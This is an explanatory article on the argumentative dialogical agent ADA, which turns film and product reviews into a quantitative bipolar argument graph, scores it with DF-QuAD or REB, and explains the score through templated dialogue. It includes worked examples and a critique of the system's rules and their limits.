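# Argumentative dialogical agents: explaining review scores through dialogue (Cocarascu, Rago and Toni, 2019)

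## Background: review scores and argument graphs

The argumentative dialogical agent (ADA) is a system that combines critics' reviews of a film into one score and answers a user's questions about how the film got that score. Oana Cocarascu, Antonio Rago and Francesca Toni of Imperial College London presented it in Montreal in May 2019 at AAMAS, the International Conference on Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems. Their paper, *Extracting dialogical explanations for review aggregations with argumentative dialogical agents*, offers ADA's score as an alternative to the Tomatometer score, which many filmgoers already know. ADA turns the reviews into an argument graph, a network whose arrows show which points count for or against which others, and uses the graph to answer questions.

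### The Tomatometer score and two complaints

The website Rotten Tomatoes collects professional critics' reviews of films and television. Its curators gather thousands of reviews a week and mark each one Fresh (positive) or Rotten (negative), and approved critics can also submit their own. The Tomatometer score is the percentage of a film's reviews that are positive. A film that scores 60% or more is itself labelled Fresh and gets a red tomato, while a film that scores below 60% is labelled Rotten and gets a green splat.

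One of Cocarascu, Rago and Toni's two complaints about Rotten Tomatoes scores is that a mildly favourable review counts for as much as a rave. Suppose 100 critics review each of two films. Ninety-five find the first merely watchable and five dislike it, so it scores 95%. Seventy think the second is a masterpiece and thirty dislike it, so it scores 70%. The ranking correctly reflects how many critics approved of each film, but not how much they approved. Marking each review Fresh or Rotten discards that information before the percentage is calculated. The 60% threshold discards still more, since a film at 61% and a film at 99% get the same tomato. An article in the statistics magazine Significance, *Review aggregators the trouble with replacing critics with consensus*, independently makes the same objection and describes a panel of critics who were ambivalent about putting any number on a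 piece they had written with care.

Cocarascu, Rago and Toni also object that the score does not reflect what a particular user cares about. A film may lose ten points because critics disliked the script, and a viewer who mainly wants to see good performances may skip it because of a fault that would not have bothered them. The viewer can find out why the film lost points only by reading the reviews.

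Both complaints concern the use of the Tomatometer score as a measure of quality or as personal advice, and neither shows the score to be wrong. Rotten Tomatoes defines it as the share of reviews that are positive, and a reader who has the reviews and their labels can check the arithmetic. ADA's own score is open to the same objections. ADA also reduces each opinion it extracts to a plus or a minus, so a rave about the acting and a more moderate compliment each become one positive vote, and the resulting score is the same for every user. But ADA adds separate counts for the acting, the writing and so on, and lets users ask about each of them. This only partly answers the first complaint, and the answer to the second comes mostly from the dialogue.

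### Arguments that attack each other

The graph comes from computational argumentation, a branch of AI that represents a debate as a network and calculates which positions in it are acceptable. Much of the field builds on *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995). Dung wanted to formalise the old saying that whoever has the last word laughs best. His framework consists of a set of arguments and a relation that specifies which of them attack which.

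Dung's opening example is a quarrel between two people, A and B, whose countries are at war. A blames B's government for blocking negotiations, because it does not recognise A's government. B replies that A's government does not recognise B's either. A answers that B's government is a terrorist government. If that is true, it justifies the refusal to recognise B's government, and so attacks B's reply. In the graph, each of these three arguments is a node. The first two attack each other, and the third attacks the second. Nothing attacks the third argument, so it stands. By defeating the second, it defends the first, so the first stands too.

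A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks another member. An argument is acceptable with respect to a set if the set defends it, meaning that each of the argument's attackers is attacked by some member of the set. A conflict-free set is admissible if all its members are acceptable with respect to it. A preferred extension is an admissible set that is not contained in any larger admissible set. The wartime quarrel has exactly one preferred extension, which consists of the first speaker's two arguments.

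In Dung's theory, only an argument's place in the graph matters, not its content. This later allowed Cocarascu and colleagues to treat "the acting" or "the director" as an argument, though neither has a premise or a conclusion.

For scoring films, though, the theory has an awkward feature: each extension either contains an argument or leaves it out, and there may be several extensions. *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, an article that marked the theory's 25th anniversary under Dung's own title, gives a medical case:

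- The guidelines favour one drug.
- A recent trial favours another.
- Some experts think the trial's evidence too thin.
- Other experts think it sufficient.

The two recommendations attack each other, the two groups of experts attack each other, and the doubts about the evidence also attack the recommendation that rests on the trial. This graph has three preferred extensions. Its grounded extension, a more cautious selection that starts from unattacked arguments, is empty because every argument has an attacker. That may represent a medical dispute fairly, but a review site needs one number per film, and a weak script should lower that number without defeating the whole case for the film.

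### Support, base scores and strength

Reviews also contain praise, which Dung's graphs can represent only indirectly. Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex (2005), in *On the Acceptability of Arguments in Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks*, used graphs with a second kind of arrow, for support. Support differs from defence because a supporter counts directly in favour of its target. In the wartime quarrel, the third argument helps the first only by attacking the argument between them. Rago, in *A Little of That Human Touch*, a 2024 overview of his work on explanation, cites user studies by Polberg and Hunter as evidence that people reason with support and distinguish it from defence.

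The meaning of support is less settled. In a later paper, *Bipolarity in argumentation graphs*, Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex observed that support has no single interpretation and compared three proposals from the literature: deductive, necessary and evidential. On the deductive reading, anyone who accepts the supporter must also accept its target. On the necessary reading, the target cannot be accepted unless the supporter is. Neither suits film reviews very well, because someone can accept that the acting is good without accepting that the film is, and a film can be good without good acting. ADA uses a looser sense, in which a supporter raises its target's score and an attacker lowers it.

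Each argument needs a starting score for other arguments to push up or down, and a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework (QBAF) supplies one. In *How Many Properties Do We Need for Gradual Argumentation?*, Baroni, Rago and Toni (2018) define a QBAF as a set of arguments, an attack relation, a support relation, and a function that gives every argument a base score, which is its value before its attackers and supporters are taken into account. A base score might reflect the authority of a source or the votes that an argument has received. ADA uses critics' votes, on a scale from 0 to 1. The older graphs are special cases of QBAFs. A QBAF with no support arrows, in which every argument has the highest possible base score, corresponds to one of Dung's graphs. QBAFs are still in use, for example in *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*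 (2026), which applies them to summaries written by language models.

The remaining piece is a gradual semantics, a rule that computes each argument's final strength from its base score and from the strengths of its attackers and supporters. Take a QBAF with three arguments: a film with a base score of 0.6, its acting with 0.5 and its writing with 0.2. Critics liked the acting, so it supports the film. They disliked the writing, so it attacks the film. No arrows point at the acting or the writing, and each keeps its base score as its strength. The film has a supporter that is stronger than its attacker, and its strength rises above 0.6. How far it rises depends on the rule. DF-QuAD, a gradual semantics that Rago, Toni and two colleagues published in 2016, puts it at 0.72. If the critics had been harsher about the writing and its base score were also 0.5, the two would cancel out and the film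 would stay at 0.6. With the writing at 0.8, DF-QuAD takes the film down to 0.42. (A larger score for the writing means more agreement that it is bad, because the arrow already carries the direction.)

Researchers have proposed many such rules and usually characterise them by general properties. Baroni and colleagues collected 29 of these properties from the literature, sorted them into 11 groups and showed that all of them follow from versions of two principles. The first, balance, requires any difference between an argument's strength and its base score to correspond to an imbalance between its attackers and its supporters, as in the example. The second, monotonicity, covers comparisons. For instance, an argument with a higher base score should not be weaker, other things being equal.

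### Why use an argument graph to explain a score?

One of the 11 groups of properties requires that an argument whose strength exceeds its base score have at least one supporter, and another requires that an argument whose strength is below its base score have at least one attacker. So if a user asks why a film ended up above its base score, a system that satisfies the first of these can always name a supporter. For this reason, Rago describes the properties of gradual semantics as the building blocks of explanations. The guarantee covers only the change from the base score, not the base score itself, which for a film in ADA comes from critics' votes on the film as a whole.

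As his other reason, Rago cites psychologists who hold that all human reasoning is argumentative, and others who hold that most statements people make when explaining something are argumentative. If they are right, users already know how to follow reasons for and against. This is a plausible motive for the design but fairly weak evidence that the design works. Rago writes that the field still has to validate its claimed advantages in user studies, and that an argument graph alone is not a sufficient explanation for a human reader, who needs it in a digestible form such as text or conversation.

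There is also an engineering reason to use a graph. ADA computes its score and draws its explanations from the same graph, so the explanations are unlikely to misrepresent how the score was computed. Many other methods start from a finished system that is hard to interpret and try to reconstruct its reasons afterwards, and the reconstruction may be wrong. However, ADA's explanations are of its own score, and they apply to a Tomatometer score only to the extent that the two scores agree and rest on the same opinions.

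Cocarascu came to this design from doctoral work on extracting argument graphs from text. *Generating argumentation frameworks from text* (Cocarascu, 2019) developed neural models for classifying whether one piece of text attacks or supports another. Because earlier models had been hard to carry over between domains, she tested hers on datasets covering different topics. She also developed methods for building whole argument graphs. Her applications included detecting deceptive reviews and extracting arguments from Rotten Tomatoes.

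Rago had worked on how to use a graph once it has been built. In his October 2018 thesis, *Gradual evaluation in argumentation frameworks*, he introduced new gradual semantics, analysed their properties, and used those properties to extract explanations for the suggestions of recommender systems, which predict what a user will like. Toni supervised both theses (Rago's jointly with Marco Aurisicchio), and the three had already published together in 2018 on explaining recommendations. ADA extracts a graph from reviews using methods like Cocarascu's, then evaluates it using methods like Rago's.

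Oksanen (2020) divides ADA's work into three stages in *ADA-X*, an undergraduate thesis that extended the system to Amazon products. ADA first extracts votes from the review texts. Each vote is one critic's positive or negative opinion of the film or one of its features. ADA then builds a QBAF from the votes. In this graph, features attack or support the film, and more specific features, such as individual actors, attack or support the features above them. Finally, ADA applies a gradual semantics to compute the film's dialectical strength, the score it offers in place of the Tomatometer's, and uses the same graph to answer the user's questions.

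## From review text to a scored argument graph

ADA starts from a tree with the film at the root, its features below it, and each sub-feature below exactly one feature. In the running example, Woody Allen's film Wonder Wheel, the features are acting, directing, writing and themes. Kate Winslet and Justin Timberlake are sub-features of acting, and the amusement park is a sub-feature of themes. The people's names come from the film's metadata, while themes can come from the reviews. Several critics mention Coney Island or a fairground, for example, and ADA treats both as terms for the amusement park. Because Allen is the film's only director, he has no separate node, and an opinion about him counts as an opinion about the directing.

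### Extracting votes

ADA processes each critic's review separately. It splits the text into sentences, then splits those at eight words that often signal a contrast: but, although, though, otherwise, however, unless, whereas and despite. Each resulting phrase should contain a single opinion. Oksanen gives the example "I liked the acting, but the cinematography was dreadful", which splits into a positive opinion of the acting and a negative opinion of the cinematography.

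A glossary links phrases to features in the tree. "Movie", "film" and "work" refer to the film; "cast", "portrayal" and "performance" to the acting; and "script", "storyline" and "character" to the writing. Specific terms take precedence over general ones, so a phrase that names Winslet produces a vote on Winslet even if it also contains "performance". A phrase that mentions two unrelated features produces a vote on each.

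ADA uses an off-the-shelf sentiment classifier for film reviews to give each phrase a polarity between −1 and 1. It discards any phrase whose polarity is weaker than 0.6 in either direction and turns the rest into positive or negative votes. If a critic has several phrases about the same feature, ADA uses the one with the strongest polarity. Cocarascu and colleagues also tried argument mining, which classifies a phrase as supporting or attacking its target, but sentiment analysis did slightly better.

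One critic of Wonder Wheel praised "a stunning performance by Winslet" and some beautiful cinematography, but complained that the film "loses its charms quickly". ADA separates the praise, which has a polarity of 0.833 and becomes a positive vote on Winslet, from the complaint, which has a polarity of −0.604 and becomes a negative vote on the film. The cinematography gets no vote because the tree has no node for it. Another critic wrote two phrases about Allen, with polarities of −0.659 and −0.500, and the first becomes a negative vote on the directing.

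The same example contains a mistake that the designers do not mention. A third critic wrote that the film, like the fairground ride that gave it its name, is entertaining. Because the phrase contains "fairground" and sub-features take precedence, its polarity of 0.741 becomes a positive vote on the amusement park, although the critic was praising the film.

The cut-off also discards some clear opinions. In an exercise on the film Inception, the designers give the sentence "The result is a knockout" a polarity of 0.5, which is too weak to count. A lower cut-off would keep the sentence but also let in more phrases that express no real opinion.

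Some errors come from assigning one sentiment to a whole phrase. Oksanen found a toothbrush review by someone who had owned "several terrible Sonicare toothbrushes before: this model is great". The sentence contains none of the eight splitting words, so ADA treats it as one phrase, connects "terrible" with "toothbrushes" and records a negative vote. It also cannot recognise that "this model" is the toothbrush under review. Similarly, if a film critic writes that great acting rescues a dreadful script, ADA gives both features the same vote. Random errors may largely cancel out across a few hundred critics, but systematic errors will not. For example, a director who makes a good film after several bad ones could lose votes when critics praise the new film by comparing it with the earlier ones. Oksanen built ADA-X partly to deal with these problems.

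### Filling in missing votes

Rotten Tomatoes shows short snippets from reviews, so most critics have votes on only one or two nodes. ADA fills some of the gaps by augmentation. If a critic has no vote on a feature, ADA takes the majority of that critic's votes on its sub-features, and leaves the gap if they tie. The critic who praised Winslet said nothing about the acting in general, so ADA adds a positive vote on the acting.

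In the film version, ADA can use votes that the acting gains in this way to fill a missing vote on the film. It does not do this with votes that themes gain, because the metadata always lists actors but some films have no themes that ADA can extract. It also does not do this with augmented votes on directing or writing when several people share the credit, since a review rarely separates their contributions. Oksanen's version for products is simpler and uses only a critic's original votes one level down.

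Augmentation never overrides an opinion that ADA has already extracted, so the critic who praised Winslet but disliked Wonder Wheel counts against the film. The complaint about the film had a polarity of −0.604, just past the cut-off. At −0.599, ADA would have discarded it and used the praise for Winslet instead, counting a critic who was bored by the film in its favour. A classifier that scored the review slightly differently could therefore reverse this vote.

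### Attacks, supports and base scores

ADA then uses the votes to add support and attack relations to the graph. A feature supports the film if it has more positive than negative votes, and attacks it if it has more negative than positive votes. A sub-feature supports its parent if critics lean the same way on both, and attacks it if they lean opposite ways. For example, an actor critics liked supports the acting node if they also liked the acting overall. If they disliked both, the actor still supports the node, because the actor strengthens the case that the acting is bad. If they liked the actor but disliked the acting overall, the actor attacks the node and so weakens its attack on the film.

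In the graph for Wonder Wheel, Winslet supports the acting, and the amusement park supports the themes. The acting and the themes support the film, while the directing attacks it. Timberlake and the writing are neutral and have no arrows.

Two formulas give the base scores:

Film: base score = 0.5 + 0.5 × (positive votes − negative votes) / number of critics

Feature or sub-feature: base score = |positive votes − negative votes| / number of critics

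The film's scale has to show whether critics are for or against the film, so 0 means that every critic is against it, 0.5 that opinion is balanced, and 1 that every critic is for it. A feature's base score measures only how far one side outnumbers the other.

Both formulas divide by all the critics, including those who have no vote on the node. Suppose 200 critics review a film. Ten mention the music and all ten love it. A hundred mention the writing, 55 favourably and 45 unfavourably. Each feature has a net vote of 10 and a base score of 0.05, even though the critics who mention the music all agree and those who mention the writing are almost evenly split. This method is defensible, because if ADA divided only by the critics who voted on a feature, one favourable remark about the costumes would give them the highest possible score. Critics also probably write most about what they think matters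 most. But the score then reflects the critics' priorities, and music has little effect on it even for a viewer who cares mainly about music.

Later work by members of the same group tries to account for the viewer's priorities. *Integrating User Preferences into Gradual Bipolar Argumentation for Personalised Decision Support* (Battaglia, Baroni and colleagues, 2025) lets a user rank features that share a parent. If a film has poor acting and good themes, its score should be no higher for a user who ranks acting above themes than for a user with no preference. *From User Preferences to Base Score Extraction Functions in Gradual Argumentation* (2026) instead derives the base scores from users' preferences.

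### Two formulas for strength

The graph is a tree, so ADA can compute strengths from the bottom up. Nodes with nothing below them keep their base scores. For the others, DF-QuAD first combines the strengths of the supporters into one number, S:

S = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…(1 − sₙ)

This is the probabilistic sum, the same formula that gives the chance that at least one of several independent events happens. DF-QuAD combines the attackers into a number A in the same way. With b for the base score, the strength is then:

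- b + (1 − b)(S − A) if S is larger
- b − b(A − S) if A is larger
- b if they are equal

Net support closes part of the gap between the base score and 1, and net attack removes part of the base score.

The restricted Euler-based semantics (REB) adds up the supporters' strengths and subtracts the attackers' strengths to get a number E. The strength is:

1 − (1 − b²) / (1 + b·e^E)

where e is the constant 2.718. When E is 0 the formula reduces to b, so under REB, too, an argument keeps its base score if the two sides balance.

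Oksanen illustrates the graph with a digital camera. The camera's features are image quality, lens and battery, and the lens has two sub-features, zoom and autofocus. The base scores are consistent with seven reviewers and the net votes below.

| Node | Net vote | Base score | Role | DF-QuAD strength | REB strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom | −2 | 0.29 | attacks lens | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Autofocus | +3 | 0.43 | supports lens | 0.43 | 0.43 |
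| Lens | +1 | 0.14 | supports camera | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Image quality | +2 | 0.29 | supports camera | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Battery | −1 | 0.14 | attacks camera | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Camera | +1 | 0.57 | root | 0.71 | 0.62 |

The camera's base score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 1/7, or 0.571, and the lens's is 1/7, or 0.143. Under DF-QuAD the calculation has three steps:

1. The lens has one supporter at 0.429 and one attacker at 0.286, a difference of 0.143. Its strength is 0.143 + 0.857 × 0.143 = 0.265.
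2. The camera's supporters are the image quality at 0.286 and the lens at 0.265. Together they give S = 1 − 0.714 × 0.735 = 0.475. The battery is the only attacker, so A = 0.143.
3. The difference is 0.332, and the camera's strength is 0.571 + 0.429 × 0.332 = 0.714.

REB uses the same graph and base scores:

1. For the lens, E = 0.429 − 0.286 = 0.143, and e^E is 1.154. The strength is 1 − 0.980 / (1 + 0.143 × 1.154) = 0.159.
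2. For the camera, E = 0.286 + 0.159 − 0.143 = 0.302, and e^E is 1.352. The strength is 1 − 0.673 / (1 + 0.571 × 1.352) = 0.620.

The features raise the camera's score by 0.14 under DF-QuAD and by 0.05 under REB, mostly because DF-QuAD responds more strongly to a small imbalance between support and attack. At the camera's base score, an extra 0.1 of net support adds about 0.04 under DF-QuAD and 0.016 under REB. The difference is larger for nodes with low base scores, such as the lens. Most features have low base scores because they are calculated by dividing by the total number of reviewers, so opinions about sub-features have very little influence on an REB score.

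### What the formulas guarantee

Cocarascu and colleagues wanted a strength measure with formal properties that would help with explanations. The main candidates are balance and monotonicity, and Baroni, Rago and Toni (2019), in *From fine-grained properties to broad principles for gradual argumentation*, distinguish a strict and a non-strict version of each. Non-strict monotonicity requires that making a supporter stronger does not lower its target's strength, while strict monotonicity requires that it raises it. Without the strict version, a user might be told that a film scored well partly because of its acting when the acting had made no difference.

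REB satisfies strict monotonicity, as Oksanen notes. Oluokun, Paulino-Passos and colleagues report in *Predicting Human Judgement in Online Debates with Argumentation* that DF-QuAD satisfies only the non-strict version. This is because DF-QuAD uses a probabilistic sum, so if one supporter has a strength of 1, S is already 1 and no further supporter can increase it. Many weaker arguments together have nearly the same effect. For example, a film might have a base score of 0.6, twenty supporters and ten attackers, with each argument having a strength of 0.3. Under DF-QuAD, S is 0.999 and A is 0.972, so the film's score rises only to 0.61, compared with 0.95 under REB.

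This was Oksanen's reason for trying REB on Amazon products, the most popular of which have thousands of reviews. The reason seems weaker than it looks, because reviews are not arguments in ADA's graph. Another thousand reviews would change the base scores but not necessarily add any arrows. The number of arrows depends on the number of features, and Oksanen's product trees had about 18 features on average. That is far fewer than thousands, though enough for some saturation if most of the features sit directly below the product. For films, DF-QuAD also came closer than REB to the existing ratings.

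REB is also limited in that an argument's strength cannot fall below the square of its base score, however many attackers it has. A film with a base score of 0.8 cannot drop below 0.64, so it would stay above Rotten Tomatoes' 60% line even if critics hated every feature in the tree. Oluokun and colleagues define attainability as the property that any strength can be reached from any base score. They report that DF-QuAD has this property, but that a close relative of REB, with 2 in place of e, does not.

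### Problems that a different formula would not fix

Augmentation can make ADA count the same opinion several times. Suppose ten critics review a film, four of them praise one actor, and ADA extracts no other votes. Augmentation adds four positive votes for the acting and then four for the film, which raises the film's base score from 0.5 to 0.7. The actor, with a base score of 0.4, supports the acting, whose strength under DF-QuAD rises from 0.4 to 0.64. The acting in turn supports the film and raises the film's strength to 0.89. If the four critics had instead praised the film itself and mentioned no features, its strength would have been only 0.7.

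ADA could avoid part of this by computing the film's base score from direct votes alone. Four compliments about the acting in general would then give the film 0.7, the same as four compliments about the film, though praise for a single actor would still give it 0.82. If ADA dropped augmentation altogether, praise for an actor would never reach the film when no critic mentioned the acting in general, because under Oksanen's rules a feature with no votes has no arrows.

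Ties are a problem too, and published versions of the rules treat them differently. Oksanen gives a tied feature no arrows. A version by ADA's designers counts it as a supporter, though they say they could have assigned no relation, and their own Wonder Wheel graph leaves neutral features unconnected. The choice usually makes no difference, because a tied feature has a base score of 0 and adds nothing, but it matters when the feature has sub-features. Suppose that, of ten critics, three praise one actor, four pan another and one praises the cast in general. After augmentation, both the acting and the film have four votes on each side. The designers' formal rule makes both actors, even the panned one, supporters of the acting, and makes the acting a supporter of the film. DF-QuAD then gives the acting 0.58 and the film 0.79, although critics are evenly divided. Oksanen's rule leaves the film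 at 0.5, which is clearly the better answer.

Even without ties, a single vote can change the score sharply. For example, a film might have 100 critics, a base score of 0.5 and a star with a net vote of +30. If the acting as a whole has a net vote of +1, the star supports it, and DF-QuAD puts the film at 0.65. If one critic then turns against the cast, the net vote on the acting becomes −1. The star now attacks the acting node, and the acting node attacks the film instead of supporting it, with a strength of only 0.007. The film's strength falls to just under 0.5, even if its base score stays the same. DF-QuAD itself responds smoothly to changes in the strengths (the "DF" stands for "discontinuity-free"). The jump comes from the step before it, where ADA turns even a nearly even vote into either support or attack.

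## How ADA answers a user's questions

Once ADA has scored the graph, a user can ask why critics thought well or badly of the film or one of its features, and what they said about it. ADA answers by filling the gaps in ready-made sentences with names from the graph. Cocarascu and colleagues introduced these templates for films, and Oksanen sets out the rules for products:

| Subject | Condition | Question | Answer |
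|---|---|---|---|
| Item | Strength above 0.5 | Why was it highly rated? | Because the *strongest supporter* was good, although the *strongest attacker* was poor |
| Item | Strength below 0.5 | Why was it poorly rated? | Because the *strongest supporter* was poor, although the *strongest attacker* was good |
| Feature | More positive votes | Why was it considered to be good? | Because the *strongest supporter* was good, although the *strongest attacker* was poor |
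| Feature | More negative votes | Why was it considered to be poor? | Because the *strongest supporter* was poor, although the *strongest attacker* was good |
| Either | More positive or more negative votes | What did users say about it being good (or poor)? | A phrase from a reviewer who voted that way |

ADA leaves out a clause when it has nothing to put in it, so its explanation of a well-liked feature with no attackers has only a "because" clause. A user can get at most a quotation about a sub-feature, since sub-features have nothing below them that could serve as a reason.

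The feature ADA mentions may differ very little in strength from one it leaves out. In the sample conversation about a camera in Oksanen's thesis, ADA attributes the high rating to the lens. But in the thesis's camera graph, image quality is the stronger supporter under DF-QuAD, at 0.29 against 0.27, so ADA should have picked image quality according to its rules.

### The dialogue about The Post

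In ADA's best-known example, about the film The Post, the acting supports the film, the writing attacks it, and the actors Meryl Streep and Tom Hanks support the acting. Kampik, Potyka and colleagues (2024), in *Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Graphs*, analyse a graph from ADA's paper that has this shape, with the directing as a further supporter of the film. They call the film "m", but it is almost certainly The Post. Working back from their results gives base scores of 0.79 for the film, 0.16 for the acting, 0.05 for the directing, 0.02 for the writing, 0.07 for Streep and 0.05 for Hanks. DF-QuAD raises the acting's score to 0.26 and the film's to 0.85.

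The user first asks why the film was highly rated. The strongest supporter is the acting and the only attacker is the writing, so ADA replies that it was "because the acting was great, although the writing was poor". The user then asks why critics considered the acting great, and ADA names Streep, whose score is higher than Hanks's (0.07 against 0.05). When the user asks what critics said about her, ADA quotes one of them: "Streep's hesitations, rue, and ultimate valor are soul-deep". In another version by the designers, ADA credits both actors, "particularly" Streep, which better suits such close scores.

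ADA's wording doesn't show how strong each opinion is. Here, "great" means a margin of 16 votes per 100 critics and "poor" means a margin of 2, but ADA would use the same words if the margins were 90 and 1. Someone who can't stand a bad script might skip The Post because ADA calls its script poor, even though critics were almost evenly split on it.

The directing never comes up, although critics liked it. The rules let a user ask about any feature, but ADABot, the phone app that Oksanen built for ADA-X, is more limited. The user taps a message and picks a question from a menu, which only covers things that ADABot's messages have already mentioned. A viewer who cares most about directing therefore could not find out what critics thought of it, which is a problem for a system meant to help people with different priorities. Oksanen's other app, ADAGraph, avoids this by showing all the features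 at once, in green or red, with a quotation for each.

Features that divide critics are also hard to find. If 45 critics love the writing and 45 hate it, the writing has a base score of 0, so it will rarely be the strongest supporter or attacker. Oksanen suggests adding a question about the most polarising features.

### From films to hotels

Two months after presenting ADA, Cocarascu, Rago and Toni applied the method to hotels as well as films in *From formal argumentation to conversational systems* (2019). They present the templates as a general way to explain a computer's output, as long as the analysis behind the output produces an argument graph.

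The hotel version supports that claim only in part. According to Oksanen, the paper expands the conversation but does not cover the language processing, even though the reviews come from TripAdvisor, where guests write less uniformly than professional critics. The designers also supplied most of the hotel features in advance, as they had for films. So the templates also work for another kind of review, but it is unclear whether ADA would extract votes from guests' reviews as reliably as from critics'.

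### Errors in the printed rules

The rule for poorly rated items is wrong as printed in Oksanen's thesis. Suppose a film has a base score of 0.4, and critics liked its acting (0.1) but disliked its writing (0.3). DF-QuAD gives the film 0.32. Under the rule, ADA would reverse the critics' opinions and say that the film was poorly rated because the acting was poor, although the writing was good.

The same wording works for a feature, because an actor whom critics panned supports the view that the acting was bad. But a supporter of the item itself is always a feature that critics liked, so the rule should put the strongest attacker after "because" and the strongest supporter after "although". The mistake doesn't show in the dialogues about The Post and the camera because both items are highly rated.

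Taken literally, the rules also prevent ADA from giving any quotation about a feature, including the one about Streep. ADA tries the rules in order and gives a quotation only if no "why" question applies. But the quotation rules require the node to have an attacker or supporter with a strength above 0, and any feature that meets this requirement already qualifies for a "why" question. The obvious fix is to drop the requirement and let the user ask both questions.

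A third gap would remain even after these corrections. For example, a film might have a base score of 0.9 and only one connected feature, the writing, which attacks it with a strength of 0.2. The film's strength is then 0.72, and ADA would answer that it was highly rated, although the writing was poor. This doesn't explain the high rating. The formal properties guarantee a supporter only when a film's strength is above its base score, but the user is asking why it is above 0.5. ADA would do better to answer that most critics liked the film as a whole.

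### What the answers are faithful to

*Argumentative Large Language Models* (2024), which builds QBAFs from the output of language models, argues that such graphs are themselves faithful explanations, much as the rules in a decision tree are. This is true of ADA's whole graph, because ADA computes its score from it. But an answer includes only a small part of the graph, and never the film's base score.

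Most of The Post's score comes from its base score. All the features together raise the film only from 0.79 to 0.85, and without the acting it would still have 0.80. It would count as highly rated even if the graph had no features. The acting is the main reason the film rose above its base score, which is a much smaller claim than the one ADA makes.

The acting may still matter more than these numbers show. If a critic praised Streep without judging the film as a whole, augmentation counted that praise as a vote for the film. Some of the 0.79 may therefore come from the acting, and deleting the acting node afterwards does not remove those votes.

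Kampik and colleagues compare four ways to measure how much one argument contributes to another's strength:

- Removal is the change in the film's strength when the node is deleted.
- Intrinsic removal first deletes the arrows that point at the node, so the acting gets no credit for its actors.
- The Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory, averages the node's effect over the possible combinations of other nodes. The values add up to the film's total change from its base score.
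- The gradient is the rate at which the film's strength changes when the node's base score changes slightly.

| Node | Removal | Intrinsic removal | Shapley value | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting | 0.051 | 0.032 | 0.045 | 0.176 |
| Streep | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.006 | 0.159 |
| Hanks | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0.156 |
| Directing | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.011 | 0.156 |
| Writing | −0.004 | −0.004 | −0.008 | −0.210 |

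The acting has the largest positive contribution on every measure, which supports ADA's choice. The order of the other features depends on the measure. Streep contributes more than the directing when measured by removal, but only about half as much as the directing by Shapley value, because she can affect the film only when the acting node is present. The removal figures add up to 0.074, more than the features' actual total contribution of 0.058, because they count some of the actors' effect twice.

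None of the four measures satisfies all the principles that Kampik and colleagues propose. In one of their graphs, deleting an argument raises the main argument's strength from 0.37 to 0.5, which suggests that the deleted argument was weakening it. But making that argument slightly stronger, instead of deleting it, also strengthens the main argument. This can happen when one argument affects another along several paths. ADA's graph is a tree with only one path from each feature to the film, so a feature cannot both help and harm the film in this way.

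Under DF-QuAD, removing the strongest direct supporter lowers an argument's score at least as much as removing any other, so by that measure ADA's choice of the strongest supporter is always a good one. But the strongest supporter may not be the feature that the most critics praised. Suppose 50 of 100 critics praise a film's directing, 30 of those 50 also praise both leads, and ADA extracts no other votes. Augmentation gives the acting a base score of 0.3 and the film 0.75. The two leads, also at 0.3 each, raise the acting to 0.66, while the directing stays at 0.5. ADA would say that the film was highly rated because the acting was good.

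That is correct when measured by removal, since deleting the acting lowers the film's score by 0.082 and deleting the directing lowers it by 0.043. By intrinsic removal, the directing ranks higher, at 0.043 against 0.038 for the acting. The second ranking seems closer to what the critics wrote, because everyone who praised the leads also praised the directing, and 20 more critics praised only the directing. ADA reports its graph correctly, but the graph counts the praise for the leads more than once.

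All these measures concern ADA's own score, but a filmgoer who asks why a film was "highly rated" may well be thinking of the Tomatometer, which uses a different threshold. ADA calls a film highly rated if it scores above 0.5, while Rotten Tomatoes requires 60% for a Fresh label. A film with 0.55 in ADA and 55% on Rotten Tomatoes would be highly rated in ADA but labelled Rotten on the site.

The quotations give users a way to catch mistakes in the graph. If someone asks what critics said about the amusement park in Wonder Wheel, ADA might quote the sentence that compares the film to a fairground ride, and the user would see that the critic was praising the film. But the rules don't require a typical quotation, and users can learn little about the other votes from one apt phrase. For some votes, ADA has nothing to quote. For example, a critic whose vote on the acting comes from praise for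 Winslet never wrote about the acting in general.

### Answering back

ADA's users can ask questions but cannot change anything. The recommender system that the same three researchers designed in 2018 gives users more control. It predicts how much a user will like a film by passing the ratings of that user and similar people through a network that links films to their genres, actors and directors. The system then builds an argument graph, in which a genre that lowered the film's predicted rating becomes an attacker and an actor who raised it becomes a supporter. A third relation covers things that had a neutralising effect.

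Suppose a user asks why the system did not recommend Catch Me If You Can. The system might answer that it was because of the film's genres, especially drama. The user can then give genres less weight, or ask for more detail and learn that the prediction about dramas was due to a low rating for Moulin Rouge. Raising that rating, or the one for drama, should raise the prediction for Catch Me If You Can.

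Unlike ADA's graph, this recommender's graph describes a calculation done elsewhere, so the explanation is faithful only if the method that extracts the graph captures every influence and gets its direction right. The advantage is that the explanation is about the user's own tastes, and the user can correct it.

In *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues* (Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), which Toni co-wrote, the user can also argue back. An AI agent and a human who know different things work through the discrepancy by exchanging arguments. ADA's users can't contribute what they know, so someone who has seen *The Post* and thought the script excellent can only ask what critics disliked about it.

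Some of this would be easy to add. *Argumentative Large Language Models* treats being able to contest a result as a benefit of QBAFs, since a person can change the graph, for instance by adding a supporter, and the result changes predictably. In ADA, a user who spotted a misread review could remove the vote that came from it. Recalculating would take almost no time. For 1,000 product reviews, Oksanen measured about 0.1 seconds for collecting the votes and building the graph after the sentiment analysis. Letting users add their own opinions would be harder to justify, because the score would no longer summarise the critics' opinions.

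ADA is also limited because users can only ask a fixed set of questions. *Argumentative Explanations for Recommendations Based on Reviews*, a dissertation on recommender systems, describes a model that detects what a user wants to know from a question in ordinary language. It also reports that interactive explanations can improve users' opinion of a system, whether they type questions or click through menus. Other researchers study how medical experts and laypeople explain their judgements in conversation, and design AI dialogue to resemble those conversations. ADA's dialogue is rudimentary by comparison. If a user does not understand an answer and repeats the question, ADA gives the same reason again.

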